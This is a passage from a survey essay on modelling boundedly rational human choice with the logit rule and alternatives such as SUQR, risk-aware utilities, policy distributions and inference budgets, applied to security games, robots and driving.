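This is largest when the three guards stand permanently at the three gates where a guard makes the most difference, leaving five gates open. At λ = 0.01, the plan should be close to this. In the structure with that estimate, the changes in guarding probability across the eight gates totaled 3.10 out of a possible 6. Any attacker who looks at such a plan can walk through the most valuable open gate. MATCH won in that structure again.

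Unlike the corridor robot, a defender with three guards cannot respond to a low λ by waiting. BRQR attributes the low estimate to the attacker rather than to a poor model, and plans for someone who picks at random.

### Was the noise wrong, or the utility?

These experiments are good evidence against one model, in which people choose by expected value with logit noise. They do not show which part of the model is wrong. People might weigh the gates by expected value but make errors that do not follow the logit rule, or they might roughly follow the logit rule with utilities that are not expected values.

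Players' choices in the first table's game suggest that the utilities were wrong. Gates 6 and 8 had no guard, so each gave the attacker 1 point for certain, and the logit rule gives them equal probabilities at every λ. Yet 24 people chose gate 8 and only 7 chose gate 6. The attacker's payoffs at the two gates differed only in the penalty for meeting a guard, 10 points at gate 6 and 3 at gate 8, which nobody could incur. Perhaps the larger number deterred people, or something about the screen drew them to the last gate. Against the BRQR plan, which also left gate 8 unguarded, the model predicted that 7% would choose gate 8, but 21% did.

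Yang and colleagues had already tried to account for part of this. They added a bonus to the attacker's utility for the gate least likely to be guarded, then compared the modified planner with BRQR in four new games. The modified planner did significantly better in two games, where BRQR's least guarded gate carried a heavy penalty for the defender and more than 10% of players had attacked it. In the other two, where that gate hardly mattered to the defender, the planners did about equally well. Both planners used the same logit noise, so the improvement came from the change to the utility.

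MATCH also relies on a model of the attacker. It needs Uₐ to decide how much the attacker loses by each mistake, and it uses the same expected values as BRQR. *Robust resource allocation in security games and ensemble modeling of adversary behavior* (2015) argues that robust planners in general rely on a weak model of the attacker, which may not match how people behave. The test therefore compared two ways of using the same doubtful utilities, and MATCH relied on them less. When researchers later gave the noise model a better utility function, it beat MATCH.

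### Planning for the worst near a fitted model

An agent can also keep the fitted model and plan for the worst errors it might contain. Nguyen, Sinha and Tambe, in *Conquering Adversary Behavioral Uncertainty in Security Games* (2016), start from a choice rule of Luce's general form, in which each target's probability is proportional to a positive weight Fᵢ. With Fᵢ = exp(λ × Uₐ(i)), this is the logit rule. Their planner assumes only that each weight lies in an interval from Lᵢ to Uᵢ, which can be wider where there is less data, and it picks the plan with the best worst-case result over those intervals. This is BRQR if the intervals have no width, and in effect maximin if they allow every weight to be anything from almost zero to extremely large.

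The effect is easy to see for the BRQR plan in the example game. With λ = 0.76, the model predicts an average of 2.1 points for the defender. Now suppose that every weight could be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction. The worst case doubles the weights of gates 1, 3, 6 and 8, where an attack hurts the defender, and halves the others. The expected payoff drops to 1.1. The real players gave the defender 1.3, so a forecast with this margin would have been about right, while the logit forecast was too optimistic. (Their choices strayed slightly outside the intervals. A factor of about 2.4 would have covered them.)

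Finding the best plan is harder than evaluating one, because each change in guarding moves all the intervals. Nguyen and colleagues turn the inner worst-case problem into a linear one, combine it with the choice of plan, and solve the combined problem by repeated approximation. They prove that the error shrinks as the approximation becomes finer. The paper has no other results and reports no games, simulated or human, so it does not establish how wide the intervals should be or how much the caution would lower the average payoff.

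*Monotonic Maximin* (Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2013) avoids choosing a width. It plans for the attacker who is worst for the defender among all those at least as likely to pick a better target as a worse one, which covers the logit rule at every λ. For any plan, the worst such attacker picks at random among their own best few targets, so with eight gates there are at most eight cases to check. The paper also criticizes MATCH because its guarantee weakens as the attacker becomes less rational. The more the attacker loses by making a mistake, the more MATCH allows the defender to lose.

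In simulated games with six targets, three guards and unrelated payoffs, their plan earned the defender an average of 0.37 against the worst attacker of this kind. The best logit plan earned 0.10, MATCH 0.01 and maximin −0.03. Their plan had to come first because it is by definition the best one against that attacker, but the simulations show that the margin can be large. It took 446 seconds to compute for ten targets, compared with a tenth of a second for MATCH, although faster approximations kept much of the advantage.

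They did not test the plan on people, and the players' choices at gates 6 and 8 give reason to doubt it. Under this rule, two targets of equal value must be equally likely to be chosen, but those players chose one of them more than three times as often as the other. Intervals that allow a factor of 2 in each direction could accommodate that preference, while a rule that relies on the order of the expected values cannot.

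## Giving the person a utility function

Under the logit rule, the most likely action is the one with the highest utility in the model, whatever the value of λ. If the model gives the wrong action the highest utility, it will also predict that action as the most likely choice. The expected-value model of the airport game had a similar problem because it rated gates 6 and 8 as equal, although players clearly preferred gate 8.

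### Three weights instead of expected value

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (2013), kept the logit rule but replaced expected value with a weighted sum of three numbers that the player sees at each target:

utility of target i = w₁ × xᵢ + w₂ × Rₐ(i) + w₃ × Pₐ(i)

Here xᵢ is the chance of a guard, Rₐ is the attacker's reward and Pₐ is the attacker's penalty, which is negative. Nguyen and colleagues called the model *subjective utility quantal response*, or *SUQR*. For online players, the fitted weights were −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15. The formula looks odd because it adds a probability to payoffs instead of multiplying them. They suggest that people may choose by simple rules of thumb, which a sum can capture.

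The new utility can change a prediction a great deal, as an example with two targets shows.

| Target | Chance of a guard | Reward | Penalty | Expected value | SUQR utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 5 | −5 | 3.0 | −0.87 |
| B | 0.4 | 9 | −2 | 4.6 | −0.91 |

The model with noise around expected value predicts that 77% of attackers choose B when λ = 0.76. SUQR predicts 49%. Lowering λ in the first model would reduce its prediction, but never below 50%.

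Under SUQR, an extra 10 percentage points of coverage deters an attacker as much as a reward 2.7 points lower, whatever the target. The penalty also affects the choice of a target with no guard, where nobody can incur it. This is hard to justify as reasoning, but it fits players' choices between gates 6 and 8, which differed only in their penalties (10 and 3, respectively). The weights make gate 8 exp(0.15 × 7), or 2.9, times as likely to be chosen as gate 6, and players chose it 3.4 times as often. The weights came from other people facing other plans.

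The weights are easy to fit. If Nᵢ of N players choose target i in a game, the log-likelihood is

w₁ Σ Nᵢxᵢ + w₂ Σ NᵢRₐ(i) + w₃ Σ NᵢPₐ(i) − N log Σ exp(utility of k)

The first three terms are linear in the weights, and the last subtracts a convex function, so the total is concave and has no false peaks where an optimizer could get stuck. At the maximum, the average coverage, reward and penalty of attacked targets are the same in the model's predictions as in the data. Nguyen and colleagues needed only 33 people playing ten games to fit the weights. Finding the defender's best plan is no easier, because that problem still has many peaks.

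### SUQR against worst-case planning

Nguyen and colleagues first tested SUQR on the 100 payoff structures from the contest that MATCH had won. SUQR's predictions passed a goodness-of-fit test in 51% of them, and the expected-value model's passed in 8%. (Pita and colleagues had counted 17 passes out of 100 at almost the same λ, perhaps because they tested a different part of the data.) A version of SUQR with two more weights, for the defender's reward and penalty, passed in only 44%.

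They then built SU-BRQR, a planner based on SUQR, and tested it in experiments where 547 people played 11,102 games. In the first experiment, online workers faced the usual eight gates and three guards. The researchers generated 1,000 payoff structures and picked 22 in which the rival planners produced clearly different plans. At least 45 people played each game, and the same people faced both plans in every comparison.

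MATCH, which limits the defender's loss from each attacker mistake, still measured those mistakes by expected value. The researchers therefore also built three improved versions, one with SUQR's utility, one with a tuned β instead of the usual 1, and one with both.

| Opponent of SU-BRQR | SU-BRQR significantly better | No significant difference | Opponent significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
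| MATCH | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| MATCH with SUQR's utility | 8 | 12 | 2 |
| MATCH with tuned β | 8 | 12 | 2 |
| MATCH with both | 5 | 14 | 3 |

The first row reverses the earlier result, in which MATCH beat the noisy planner 42 to 6. The last row is the fairest comparison between noise and worst-case planning, since both planners use the same description of the attacker, and 5 to 3 is too close to favour either. Nguyen and colleagues still prefer SU-BRQR, partly because tuning β means computing a plan for each of 100 values. The tuning picks the β whose plan does best against simulated SUQR attackers, so the strongest version of MATCH also relies partly on the noise model.

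In a second experiment, 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit played the same 22 structures. SU-BRQR kept the weights it had learned from online workers. It beat DOBSS, which assumes a best-responding attacker, in all 22 structures, and the difference was significant in 19. Against MATCH it won 6, lost 3 and drew 13. Its average was higher than MATCH's in only half of the structures, so this result is much weaker support for SUQR.

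The third experiment had 24 targets and nine guards. With the old weights, SU-BRQR won 8 structures, lost 3 and drew 11. The researchers then refitted the weights to 388 choices from this larger game and recruited players again, and the result improved to 11 wins, 1 loss and 10 draws. They tested the new weights on all 22 structures, whereas Pita and colleagues tried their refitted λ only on structures that the noisy planner had already lost, so the improvement here is less likely to be luck.

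The refitted weights show how much the players and the setting matter. The last column applies each set to the two-target example.

| Players | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | Predicted share choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | −9.85 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 49% |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | −11.0 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 73% |
| Online workers, 24 targets | −15.29 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 52% |

With the experts' weights, the prediction is close to the expected-value model's. This fits with how they played, since they earned more than the online workers in 34 of 44 games. The researchers had too little access to the experts to test a plan built on the experts' weights.

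### Other people's payoffs, and risk

In negotiation, people often care about what the other side gets. Gal, Pfeffer and colleagues (2004) learned a utility function for people who accept or reject a proposed exchange, and used it to build a computer that makes proposals. Ficici and Pfeffer (2008), in *Modeling how Humans Reason about Others with Partial Information*, extended this work to a game in which two proposers compete to trade coloured chips with one responder. The chips let players move towards a goal on a board. The core of the utility function is

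utility of an offer = w₁ × own benefit + w₂ × other player's benefit

and the logit rule turns it into probabilities. The model also sorts people into two types with different weights. Ficici and Pfeffer fitted it to games between people and then built two kinds of artificial proposer. An imitator makes the offer that the model rates most likely for a person. A planner uses the model to predict the other two players and makes the offer with the highest expected gain for itself. The table compares the best agent of each kind with human proposers over 45 starting positions.

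| Proposer | Offers accepted | Proposer's total gain | Responder's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24.9 | 1,693 | 1,851 |
| Imitator | 25.9 | 1,739 | 1,870 |
| Planner | 15.2 | 1,575 | 572 |

The planner tried to maximize only its own gain, yet it gained less than the imitator. Ficici and Pfeffer suspect that their model of the responder did not generalize to the new participants, so it predicted that people would accept aggressive offers that they refused. A planner is especially vulnerable to such errors because it looks for the offer with the highest predicted gain, which is often one whose chance of acceptance the model overestimates. The imitator used the same responder model but stayed closer to offers that people make.

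A weight on the other player's benefit does not necessarily indicate kindness, since someone may make a generous offer to avoid having a mean one refused. Ficici and Pfeffer acknowledge that if the model leaves out this reasoning, the fitted weights mix what proposers want with what they expect the responder to do.

Risk is another common reason people depart from expected value. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues) studied a task in which a person and a robot arm stack cups into a tower. A stable tower earns 20 points. An unstable one earns 105 but collapses 80% of the time, so its expected value is 21. In an online study with 50 people, 84% preferred the stable tower. The logit rule with expected value can't predict more than 50% for the stable tower at any λ, because its expected value is one point lower.

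Kwon and colleagues therefore put *prospect theory*, a model of risky choice from behavioural economics, inside the logit rule. It converts gains to utility with a curve such as R^a, with a below 1, so that each extra point adds less utility. It also can weight losses more heavily than gains, and it replaces each probability with a distorted one. The curve alone can explain the preference for the stable tower. With a = 0.5, the stable tower has a utility of √20, or 4.5, and the unstable one has an expected utility of 0.2 × √105, or 2.0.

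They fitted both models to the same choices they used for scoring, which favours the model with more parameters. A test with 17 people in computer mazes was stricter because the researchers fitted each person's parameters in one maze and predicted their moves in another. The risk-aware model again predicted better. In the second maze, 12 of the 17 tried for a 5% chance of 25 points when they could have had 2 points for certain. People who reject one gamble may therefore seek another, and a model that makes everyone cautious would fail to predict this.

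The better predictions also helped the robot. In a laboratory study with ten people, three quarters of the towers were stable. The arm that used the expected-value model reached for the cups needed for the unstable tower and often got in the person's way. With the risk-aware model, the pair finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance. Participants also rated the work as more efficient, although their preference for the risk-aware arm was not quite statistically significant.

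### Learning what drivers want

With enough data, a model can use many more features. *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (Song, 2026) predicted when drivers on German motorways would cut into a tight gap in the next lane. The model learns weights for features such as safety, comfort and speed advantage, and the logit rule turns the resulting utilities into a probability of cutting in. Song compared it with an earlier quantal response model whose utility had a fixed form based on simulated acceleration and braking.

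When Song's most precise model predicted a cut-in, it was right 51.0% of the time, compared with 4.4% for the earlier model. The 4.4% figure is doubtful. Cut-ins made up 21.5% of the situations, and the earlier model reportedly predicted 39% of them. With a precision of 4.4%, it would have had to predict almost twice as many cut-ins as there were situations. Random guessing, which would be right 21.5% of the time, is a safer comparison.

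Song's model caught 24% of the cut-ins, and a version that used the recent history of each encounter caught 49%, with a precision of 42%. Both versions were less accurate overall than a rule that always predicts "stay". Song accepted this to detect a rarer and more dangerous event, and gave cut-ins extra weight in training. As a result, the predicted probabilities tend to be higher than the actual frequencies. This may suit a warning system, but a car that used these probabilities to choose its actions would be too cautious unless someone corrected them.

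### Noise or preference?

The logit rule depends only on the product of λ and utility, so doubling every utility and halving λ changes no prediction, and no number of observed choices can separate λ from the scale of the utilities. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) gives the example of a careful player with little at stake, who behaves exactly like a careless player with a lot at stake. An observer who assumes the wrong λ recovers utilities that are all too large or too small by the same factor.

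Researchers deal with this by fixing a unit. Nguyen and colleagues set λ to 1 and let the weights absorb it, and Song's model also absorbs λ into its weights. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) instead requires non-negative weights that add up to 1. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) sets the utility of the worst outcome to 0 and that of the best to 1. These conventions give λ a definite value but do not measure how much anyone cares. Two people can have the same λ on the 0-to-1 scale even if one cares far more about the outcome and chooses more carelessly. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) calls any claim about the right noise level "vacuous without fixing the reward scale".

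Ratios between weights do not depend on the unit. If the intelligence experts had differed from the online workers only in being less noisy, all three of their weights would have been larger by the same factor. But their weight on coverage was 12% larger, their weight on reward 46% larger and their weight on the penalty 133% larger, so they also traded the three features off differently.

Limits on the weights can blur this distinction. Song restricted every weight to between −2 and 2, and three of the four weights quoted for the simplest model are exactly 2.000. Song interprets the weights as drivers' priorities, but the limit may hide their true ratios. Because the weights include λ, the limit also caps how decisive the model's drivers can be.

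An agent that only predicts the same kind of choice can use the product of λ and the utilities and ignore the ambiguity. The ambiguity matters when one factor changes and the other does not. If a person starts to hurry and chooses more carelessly, the agent should lower λ and leave the utilities unchanged. If the person's goal has become less important to them, the predictions change in the same way, but an assistant that weighs their wishes against someone else's should treat the two cases differently.

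A more flexible utility function makes the problem worse, because a change in its shape, as well as its scale, can then offset a change in noise. In the cup task, a person with a strongly curved utility (a = 0.5) and λ = 0.68 would choose the stable tower 84% of the time, and so would a person with a nearly straight one (a = 0.9) and λ = 1.0. If the prize for the unstable tower rises from 105 to 200 points, the first person still chooses the stable tower 75% of the time, but the second almost never does. Choices between one pair of towers cannot distinguish the two models, but choices between towers with several different prizes could.

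In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) studied language models playing games about shared resources. They fitted preferences together with several kinds of imperfect choice, including short-sighted planning, a tendency to repeat the last action and occasional random lapses. They warn that researchers who assume perfect choice can mistake a reasoning error for a preference. Joint fitting improved predictions on unseen data, and models fitted in one game had some predictive value in others. Researchers can have language models play as many games as they like, but data from people may be too scarce to separate so many mechanisms.

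### Why a few mistakes make utilities easier to learn

Once the unit is fixed, noise becomes useful to someone trying to learn what a person wants. Wu, Shen and colleagues, in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022), proved this for an agent that commits to a plan and then watches the person respond. Under the logit rule, for any two of the person's actions j and k,

u(j) − u(k) = log(P(j) / P(k)) / λ

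We can therefore infer how far apart the utilities are from how often a person chooses each action. In the corridor, a walker with λ = 2 who goes left 60% of the time must have a utility gap of about 0.2. If the person best-responds, we can infer only which action has the highest utility, so a walker who always goes left could have a gap of 0.001 or 50.

If the agent can see the person's exact probabilities, it can recover every utility gap in the game by trying each of its own m actions once, however many actions the person has. If it sees only one response at a time, it needs more observations, roughly in proportion to m divided by the probability of the rarest response. Earlier methods for learning from perfect responses could need a number of observations that grows exponentially with the size of the game.

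Wu and colleagues give an example in which the missing information is costly. Each cell shows the agent's payoff, then the person's.

| Agent's action | Person picks A | Person picks B |
|---|---|---|
| X | 100, 0.9 | 0.9, 1 |
| Y | −99, 0.9 | 1.1, 1 |

A perfect player always picks B, so an agent that expects perfect play chooses Y to gain an extra 0.2. It also never sees anyone choose A, so it cannot learn how close A is to B in value. A person with λ = 8 picks A 31% of the time. If the agent chooses Y with this person, it loses about 30 per game, while X would gain it about 32.

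Too much noise makes utility harder to infer, since purely random choices carry no information about it. For the corridor's gap of 0.2, the most informative value is λ = 12, at which the walker takes the better side 92% of the time. An observer can then estimate the gap to within about 0.03 from a hundred passes, compared with about 0.10 at λ = 2. At λ = 40, a hundred passes would probably include no mistakes, so the observer could only put a lower limit on the gap. Wu and colleagues suggest that when responses concentrate on one action, the agent should mix some randomness into its plan to make the person's choice less clear-cut. This helped in their simulations, but the advantage shrank as λ grew.

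The proof assumes that the person follows the logit rule and that the agent knows λ. If the assumed λ is twice the true one, every inferred utility gap is half its true size. All the tests used artificial games, some with ten million simulated responses, so they do not show how well the method would work with a few dozen real choices. The method also learns a separate utility for every cell of one game, whereas SUQR uses only three weights. Those weights are a much cruder description, but a defender can apply them to a target that nobody has attacked.

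### When people want different things

One set of weights describes a whole group as if it were a single person. Suppose half of all attackers prefer B by a utility gap of 7, and the other half prefer A by a gap of 1. Together they choose B 63% of the time. An attacker with the average weights would prefer B by a gap of 3 and choose it 95% of the time. A defender who planned for this average attacker would expect 5% of attacks to hit A, but 37% would.

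Yang, Ford and colleagues (2014), in *Adaptive Resource Allocation for Wildlife Protection against Illegal Poachers*, found large differences of this kind in data from about 760 people who had each played 25 to 30 security games. Fitting separate SUQR weights for each person raised the typical probability that the model gave to their held-out choices from about 19% to 32%, a factor of 1.70. The weights followed roughly a bell curve across people. *Bayesian SUQR* therefore assumes that each attacker's weights are a draw from a normal distribution, and it chooses the plan with the best average result over that distribution. (The factor of 1.70 overstates the benefit for most defenders, because it requires past choices by the same person. Against a stranger, the model has only the distribution.)

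Yang and colleagues developed the method for ranger patrols in Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. Their system, PAWS, can fit weights for an individual poacher only when rangers catch one who confesses to earlier crimes, which is rare. Usually rangers find a snare and never learn who set it. PAWS therefore first fits the distribution of weights to captured poachers, then adjusts it so that the predicted pattern of crimes matches the anonymous snares. In simulations with 20 targets, this worked better than using either kind of data alone, and all the learning methods did better than maximin.

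*Robust SUQR* takes a set of plausible weights and picks the plan with the best worst-case result across them, without assuming any distribution. Haskell, Kar and colleagues (2014) designed it in *Robust Protection of Fisheries with COmPASS* for US Coast Guard patrols against illegal fishing in the Gulf of Mexico, where they had too little data to justify a bell curve. In the two-group example, suppose the defender loses 10 if A is attacked and 2 if B is attacked. The same plan then scores very differently under the three methods.

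| Method | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| One attacker with average weights | 2.4 |
| Bayesian SUQR, half of each group | 4.9 |
| Robust SUQR, worst group | 7.8 |

The Bayesian figure is correct if the estimated proportions of attackers in each group are correct. The robust figure would be correct only if every attacker belonged to the worse group, but it doesn't require estimating those proportions.

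Haskell and colleagues build the set from recent incursions by fitting the three weights separately to each one and keeping the most extreme results. A single choice is very little evidence for three weights, so it can push the estimates to whatever limits the researcher has chosen, much as ten passes on the left led to an infinite λ. The set may therefore reflect those limits as much as the fishermen. In simulations based on real fish data, the robust plan beat both maximin and SUQR with fixed weights, though the researchers scored the plans by their worst case, which favours the robust one. More surprisingly, SUQR with fixed weights did worse than maximin, which uses no model of the fishermen. So even a good utility function can make the worst case worse if the defender treats one set of weights as certain.

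Both methods also depend on what the defender can observe. Rangers later used PAWS in south-east Asia, and Nguyen et al. (2016) point out that its SUQR model assumes rangers see every sign of poaching. But rangers find snares mostly where they patrol. The data therefore include fewer of the snares set by poachers who avoid patrols, so the fitted weights can understate poachers' fear of patrols. Collecting more data in the same way would not correct this error.

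## Mistakes that are not random

Even with the right utility function, the logit rule treats every choice as an independent draw whose probabilities depend only on the utilities. It leaves out which options are similar, what the person did yesterday and what other people are doing. People's mistakes can depend on all of these, and when they do, changing λ does not help much.

### One route recorded twice

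Suppose two equally good routes lead around an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right. The logit rule gives each a probability of 1/2. If the robot's planner records the right-hand route as two almost identical paths, there are three equally good options, and the probability of going right rises to 2/3, even though nothing has changed for the walker. Luce's axiom has this problem with near-duplicate options.

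Recording an option n times has the same effect as adding ln(n)/λ to its utility. In the corridor at λ = 2, a second copy of "go right" adds 0.35, which is more than the learned gap of 0.2, so P(left) falls from 60% to 43%. The distortion is largest when λ is low, which is when the model's predictions are supposed to be most cautious.

A short menu of actions seldom contains copies. But a walker or a robot arm can move along infinitely many paths, and a planner that samples some of them will find many similar paths in open space and few through a narrow gap. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, correct for this by dividing each path's weight by the amount of similar company it has:

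P(path) ∝ exp(λ × u(path)) / Σ s(path, other path)

The sum runs over all recorded paths, including the path itself. The similarity s is 1 when two paths have identical features, such as length and distance from the obstacle, and falls towards 0 as their features differ more. The table applies the formula to the example with one left-hand path and two right-hand ones.

| Similarity of the two right-hand paths | Left | Right, both paths together |
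|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as the logit rule) | 33% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 57% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

The result depends on how quickly similarity fades with distance, and Bobu and colleagues choose that setting automatically from the sampled paths. (Their published formula counts each path's similarity to itself, which would always favour the narrowest setting and bring back the logit rule. The usual fix is to leave each path out of its own sum.)

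They tested the idea on 77 online participants. Of the 40 who chose between one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. The other 37 saw two extra right-hand routes of the same length, and 41% of them went left. The logit rule had predicted 23%, while LESS, treating the three right-hand routes as exact copies, had predicted 47.5%. The result differs significantly from the logit prediction but not from the LESS one, though with so few people the true share could be anywhere from about 26% to 56%. People also favoured one of the three right-hand routes over the other two, which neither model predicted.

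Twelve people then guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a coffee mug, for example keeping it away from a laptop. The robot had to infer from one demonstration what the person cared about. It could not sum over every possible path, as the logit rule requires, so it used random samples of paths. Bobu and colleagues measured how much its conclusions changed from one sample to the next. In the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent conclusions than the logit rule with samples of 10, 30 or 100 paths. There was no significant difference with 300 or 1,000.

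The result reversed when the robot learned from all 12 demonstrations at once. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot learns most under the logit rule from demonstrations with few similar alternatives. A set of 12 usually includes some of these, and they dominate the inference whichever sample the robot uses. This makes the inferred preferences consistent, but the arm experiment could not test whether they were correct, because nobody knew the participants' true preferences. In simulations, where the researchers could check accuracy, each model inferred preferences best from behaviour it had generated itself.

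### The same mistake every day

Someone who walks to work by the longer of two routes every day is perfectly predictable. But if the walker's utility is known to fall with distance, the logit rule can't give the longer route more than half the probability at any λ. The best fit is λ = 0, which gives each route a probability of one half, so the log loss stays at 0.69 a day for as long as the habit lasts.

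An agent could instead conclude that the person likes the longer route, which would correct its predictions. But if the person has just never looked at a map, an assistant that acts on this conclusion will send them the long way round in the next city too.

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, keep the goal fixed and put the randomness somewhere else. A *policy* is a complete rule for what to do in every situation. In their model a person draws one policy and then sticks to it:

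P(policy) ∝ base weight × exp(λ × expected total utility of the policy)

The base weight favours policies that nearly always do the same thing in the same situation. Each action the agent observes then shifts probability towards the policies that would have produced it. The logit rule can't learn this way because, with the utilities and λ fixed, earlier actions don't affect its next forecast.

We can try this in the corridor with a walker who always goes right, although the learned utilities favour left by 0.2. A policy here is a fixed probability of going left. The table uses λ = 2 and Laidlaw and Dragan's base weight. To keep the numbers simple, it also uses the average utility per encounter instead of the total.

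| Observed | P(right), logit rule | P(right), policy distribution | Robot using the policy distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 42.9% | Wait |
| One right | 40% | 83.5% | Wait |
| Two rights | 40% | 90.7% | Wait |
| Three rights | 40% | 93.6% | Go left |

After three encounters the robot has learned the habit and can pass on the left, whereas a robot that adjusts only λ would wait forever. How quickly the robot learns depends on how the model adds up utility. If the model sums over a hundred future encounters, a loss of 0.2 each time becomes a loss of 20, and the robot would need much more evidence before it inferred that anyone had a habit that lost so much utility. Laidlaw and Dragan accept that their model, like the logit rule, may do badly with people who are far from optimal.

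### Habits in the kitchen

In Overcooked, a partner's habits matter a great deal. Carroll and colleagues watched people play with agents that had trained only with other agents. In one kitchen, the agent used only the upper of two pots and waited for its partner to deliver a soup while the partner filled the lower one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it acted as if everyone would go round in one direction and kept colliding with people until they gave way. An agent that had trained with a model that imitated people used both pots and often adapted to the other player's route. It outscored the self-trained agents in three of the five kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two.

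Imitation can capture a habit without explaining it, but Carroll and colleagues had to record people in each kitchen and fit a separate model for each one. In two of the five kitchens, the imitation model still represented people very poorly, which may be why the agent trained with it gained little.

Laidlaw and Dragan tried to do without the recordings. They trained a neural network that takes the situation and a list of 1,000 random numbers and outputs action probabilities. Each list of numbers gives a different policy. The training rewards policies for cooking a lot of soup and for differing from one another. They then ran 50,000 of these policies through simulated games and trained a second network to predict a player's next action from everything the player had done so far. Neither step uses human data, but both require a lot of computing and a known goal.

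They compared the models' log loss on Carroll and colleagues' recordings from three kitchens.

| Model | Human data before the game | Accuracy of its probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Logit rule | None | No better than random guessing |
| Policy distribution | None | Nearly as good as imitation |
| Imitation | Roughly 6 to 8 games per kitchen | Best or close to it |

The policy distribution reached this accuracy by adapting to each player during a game of about three minutes. For each kitchen, Laidlaw and Dragan show a player who repeats the same poor move in the same position. The policy distribution learns to predict that move, but the logit rule never does.

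The comparison overstates the strengths of the policy distribution in two ways. First, Laidlaw and Dragan write that imitation needs "vast amounts" of human data, but six to eight three-minute games amount to less than half an hour of play per kitchen. Second, most of the recorded actions were "stay", meaning the player did nothing. A model with random policies and no information about the goal scored about as well as the policy distribution, largely because it learned to predict "stay". With those actions removed, the random policies did badly. The logit rule improved but still did worse than the policy distribution, which picked the right action slightly less often than imitation.

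Better forecasts also produced better partners, at least in simulation. Agents that trained with the policy distribution outscored agents that trained with the logit rule in all three kitchens, and scored close to those that trained with an imitation model. Their partner in this test was an imitation of people, so the test doesn't show how they would do with a person. Surprisingly, giving the agents a memory of what their partner had done made little difference, perhaps because agents with memory are hard to train.

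### Running out of thinking time

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, a 2026 paper about inferring goals from people who are still learning, points out that to follow the logit rule exactly, a person would have to know the value of every action perfectly and only then choose with some noise. The paper therefore does not count the rule as a model of bounded rationality. Many real mistakes happen earlier, when the person is still working out what each action is worth.

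*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) illustrates this with two mazes. A walker prefers an orange star to a blue one. In the first maze, the route to the orange star is easy to find, and the walker goes to it. In the second, the orange star is just as close, but finding the route takes more searching, and the walker goes to the blue star. Because the utilities are the same in both mazes, the logit rule gives the same prediction for both.

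Their model replaces noise with a *budget*, the number of steps a person can think before acting. The model needs a search method that can stop after any number of steps and still return an answer. A computer can run the search once up to the largest budget and record the choice at every smaller one, so fitting a distribution of budgets takes little more time than fitting one. In the model, a person with a small budget makes the same mistake every time they face the same maze, and the budget also predicts where mistakes will occur.

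The largest gain came from simulated walkers in mazes. The budget model predicted 44% of their moves and the logit model 20%, but the researchers had used the budget model to generate the walkers. The gain was far smaller with people. In chess, the budget model predicted 44.17% of moves, using a separate distribution of budgets for each group of players of similar strength. A model that varied a different setting of the same search predicted 43.77%, and a model with no search predicted 42.06%. In a game where one player describes a colour and another picks it out, the budget model was 0.1 points better than a noise model when the researchers grouped players by skill, and 0.8 points worse when they grouped rounds by difficulty.

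The fitted budgets rose with a chess player's rating, the strength of the opponent and the time allowed for each move. An assistant could use such an estimate to decide how to help. Someone who wants the orange star but walks to the blue one because they can't find the way needs a hint. An agent that assumed they wanted the blue star would help them go to the wrong place.

Limited attention causes similar trouble. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulated 100 drives by a driver who overlooked some kinds of obstacle, then fitted a conventional model to them with adjustable rewards, logit noise, random lapses and a discount on future rewards. No combination of these settings captured the driving well. The researchers had looked for a scenario where this would happen, so the result shows that such cases exist but not how common they are.

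*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) proposes a simpler repair, which is to let λ vary from place to place. This could describe a walker who chooses well in an open hall and badly at a confusing junction, but not one who always takes the same wrong turning there. In that case the best λ for the junction is 0, so the model again predicts that both turnings are equally likely.

### When two people's actions go together

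Two people who meet often may coordinate how they pass each other, perhaps by a glance or a local custom. Suppose they never collide, and the first person passes on the left half the time and on the right the other half. To an observer who watches only one of them, that person's choices look random. A model that treats the two people's choices as independent would wrongly predict a collision in half of all encounters.

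*Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, is the excess log loss from predicting probabilities q when the observed frequencies are p:

KL = Σ p(a) × log(p(a) / q(a))

The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions match exactly. For the two walkers it is log 2, or 0.69. Predicting 57% for something that happens half the time gives a much smaller value, about 0.01.

*Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, October 2026) models such links by adding noise to the older idea of a *correlated equilibrium*. In a correlated equilibrium, an imaginary mediator draws a combination of actions and privately tells each player which one to take, with probabilities set so that no player expects to gain by disobeying. The new model allows an expected gain from disobeying, up to a limit called the *slack*. Of all the distributions within that limit, it uses the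 one with the highest entropy. The result is an exact correlated equilibrium when the slack is zero, and every outcome is equally likely when the slack is large enough.

They fitted the model to twelve two-player games, with two actions per player, from an earlier experiment by Selten and Chmura. In that experiment, 108 groups of eight people played 200 rounds each.

| Model | Fitted numbers per game | Mean KL divergence |
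|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0 | 0.0847 |
| Logit equilibrium | 1 | 0.0093 |
| Correlated, one slack for everyone | 1 | 0.0072 |
| Correlated, one slack per player | 2 | 0.0057 |
| Correlated, one slack per action | 4 | 0.0040 |

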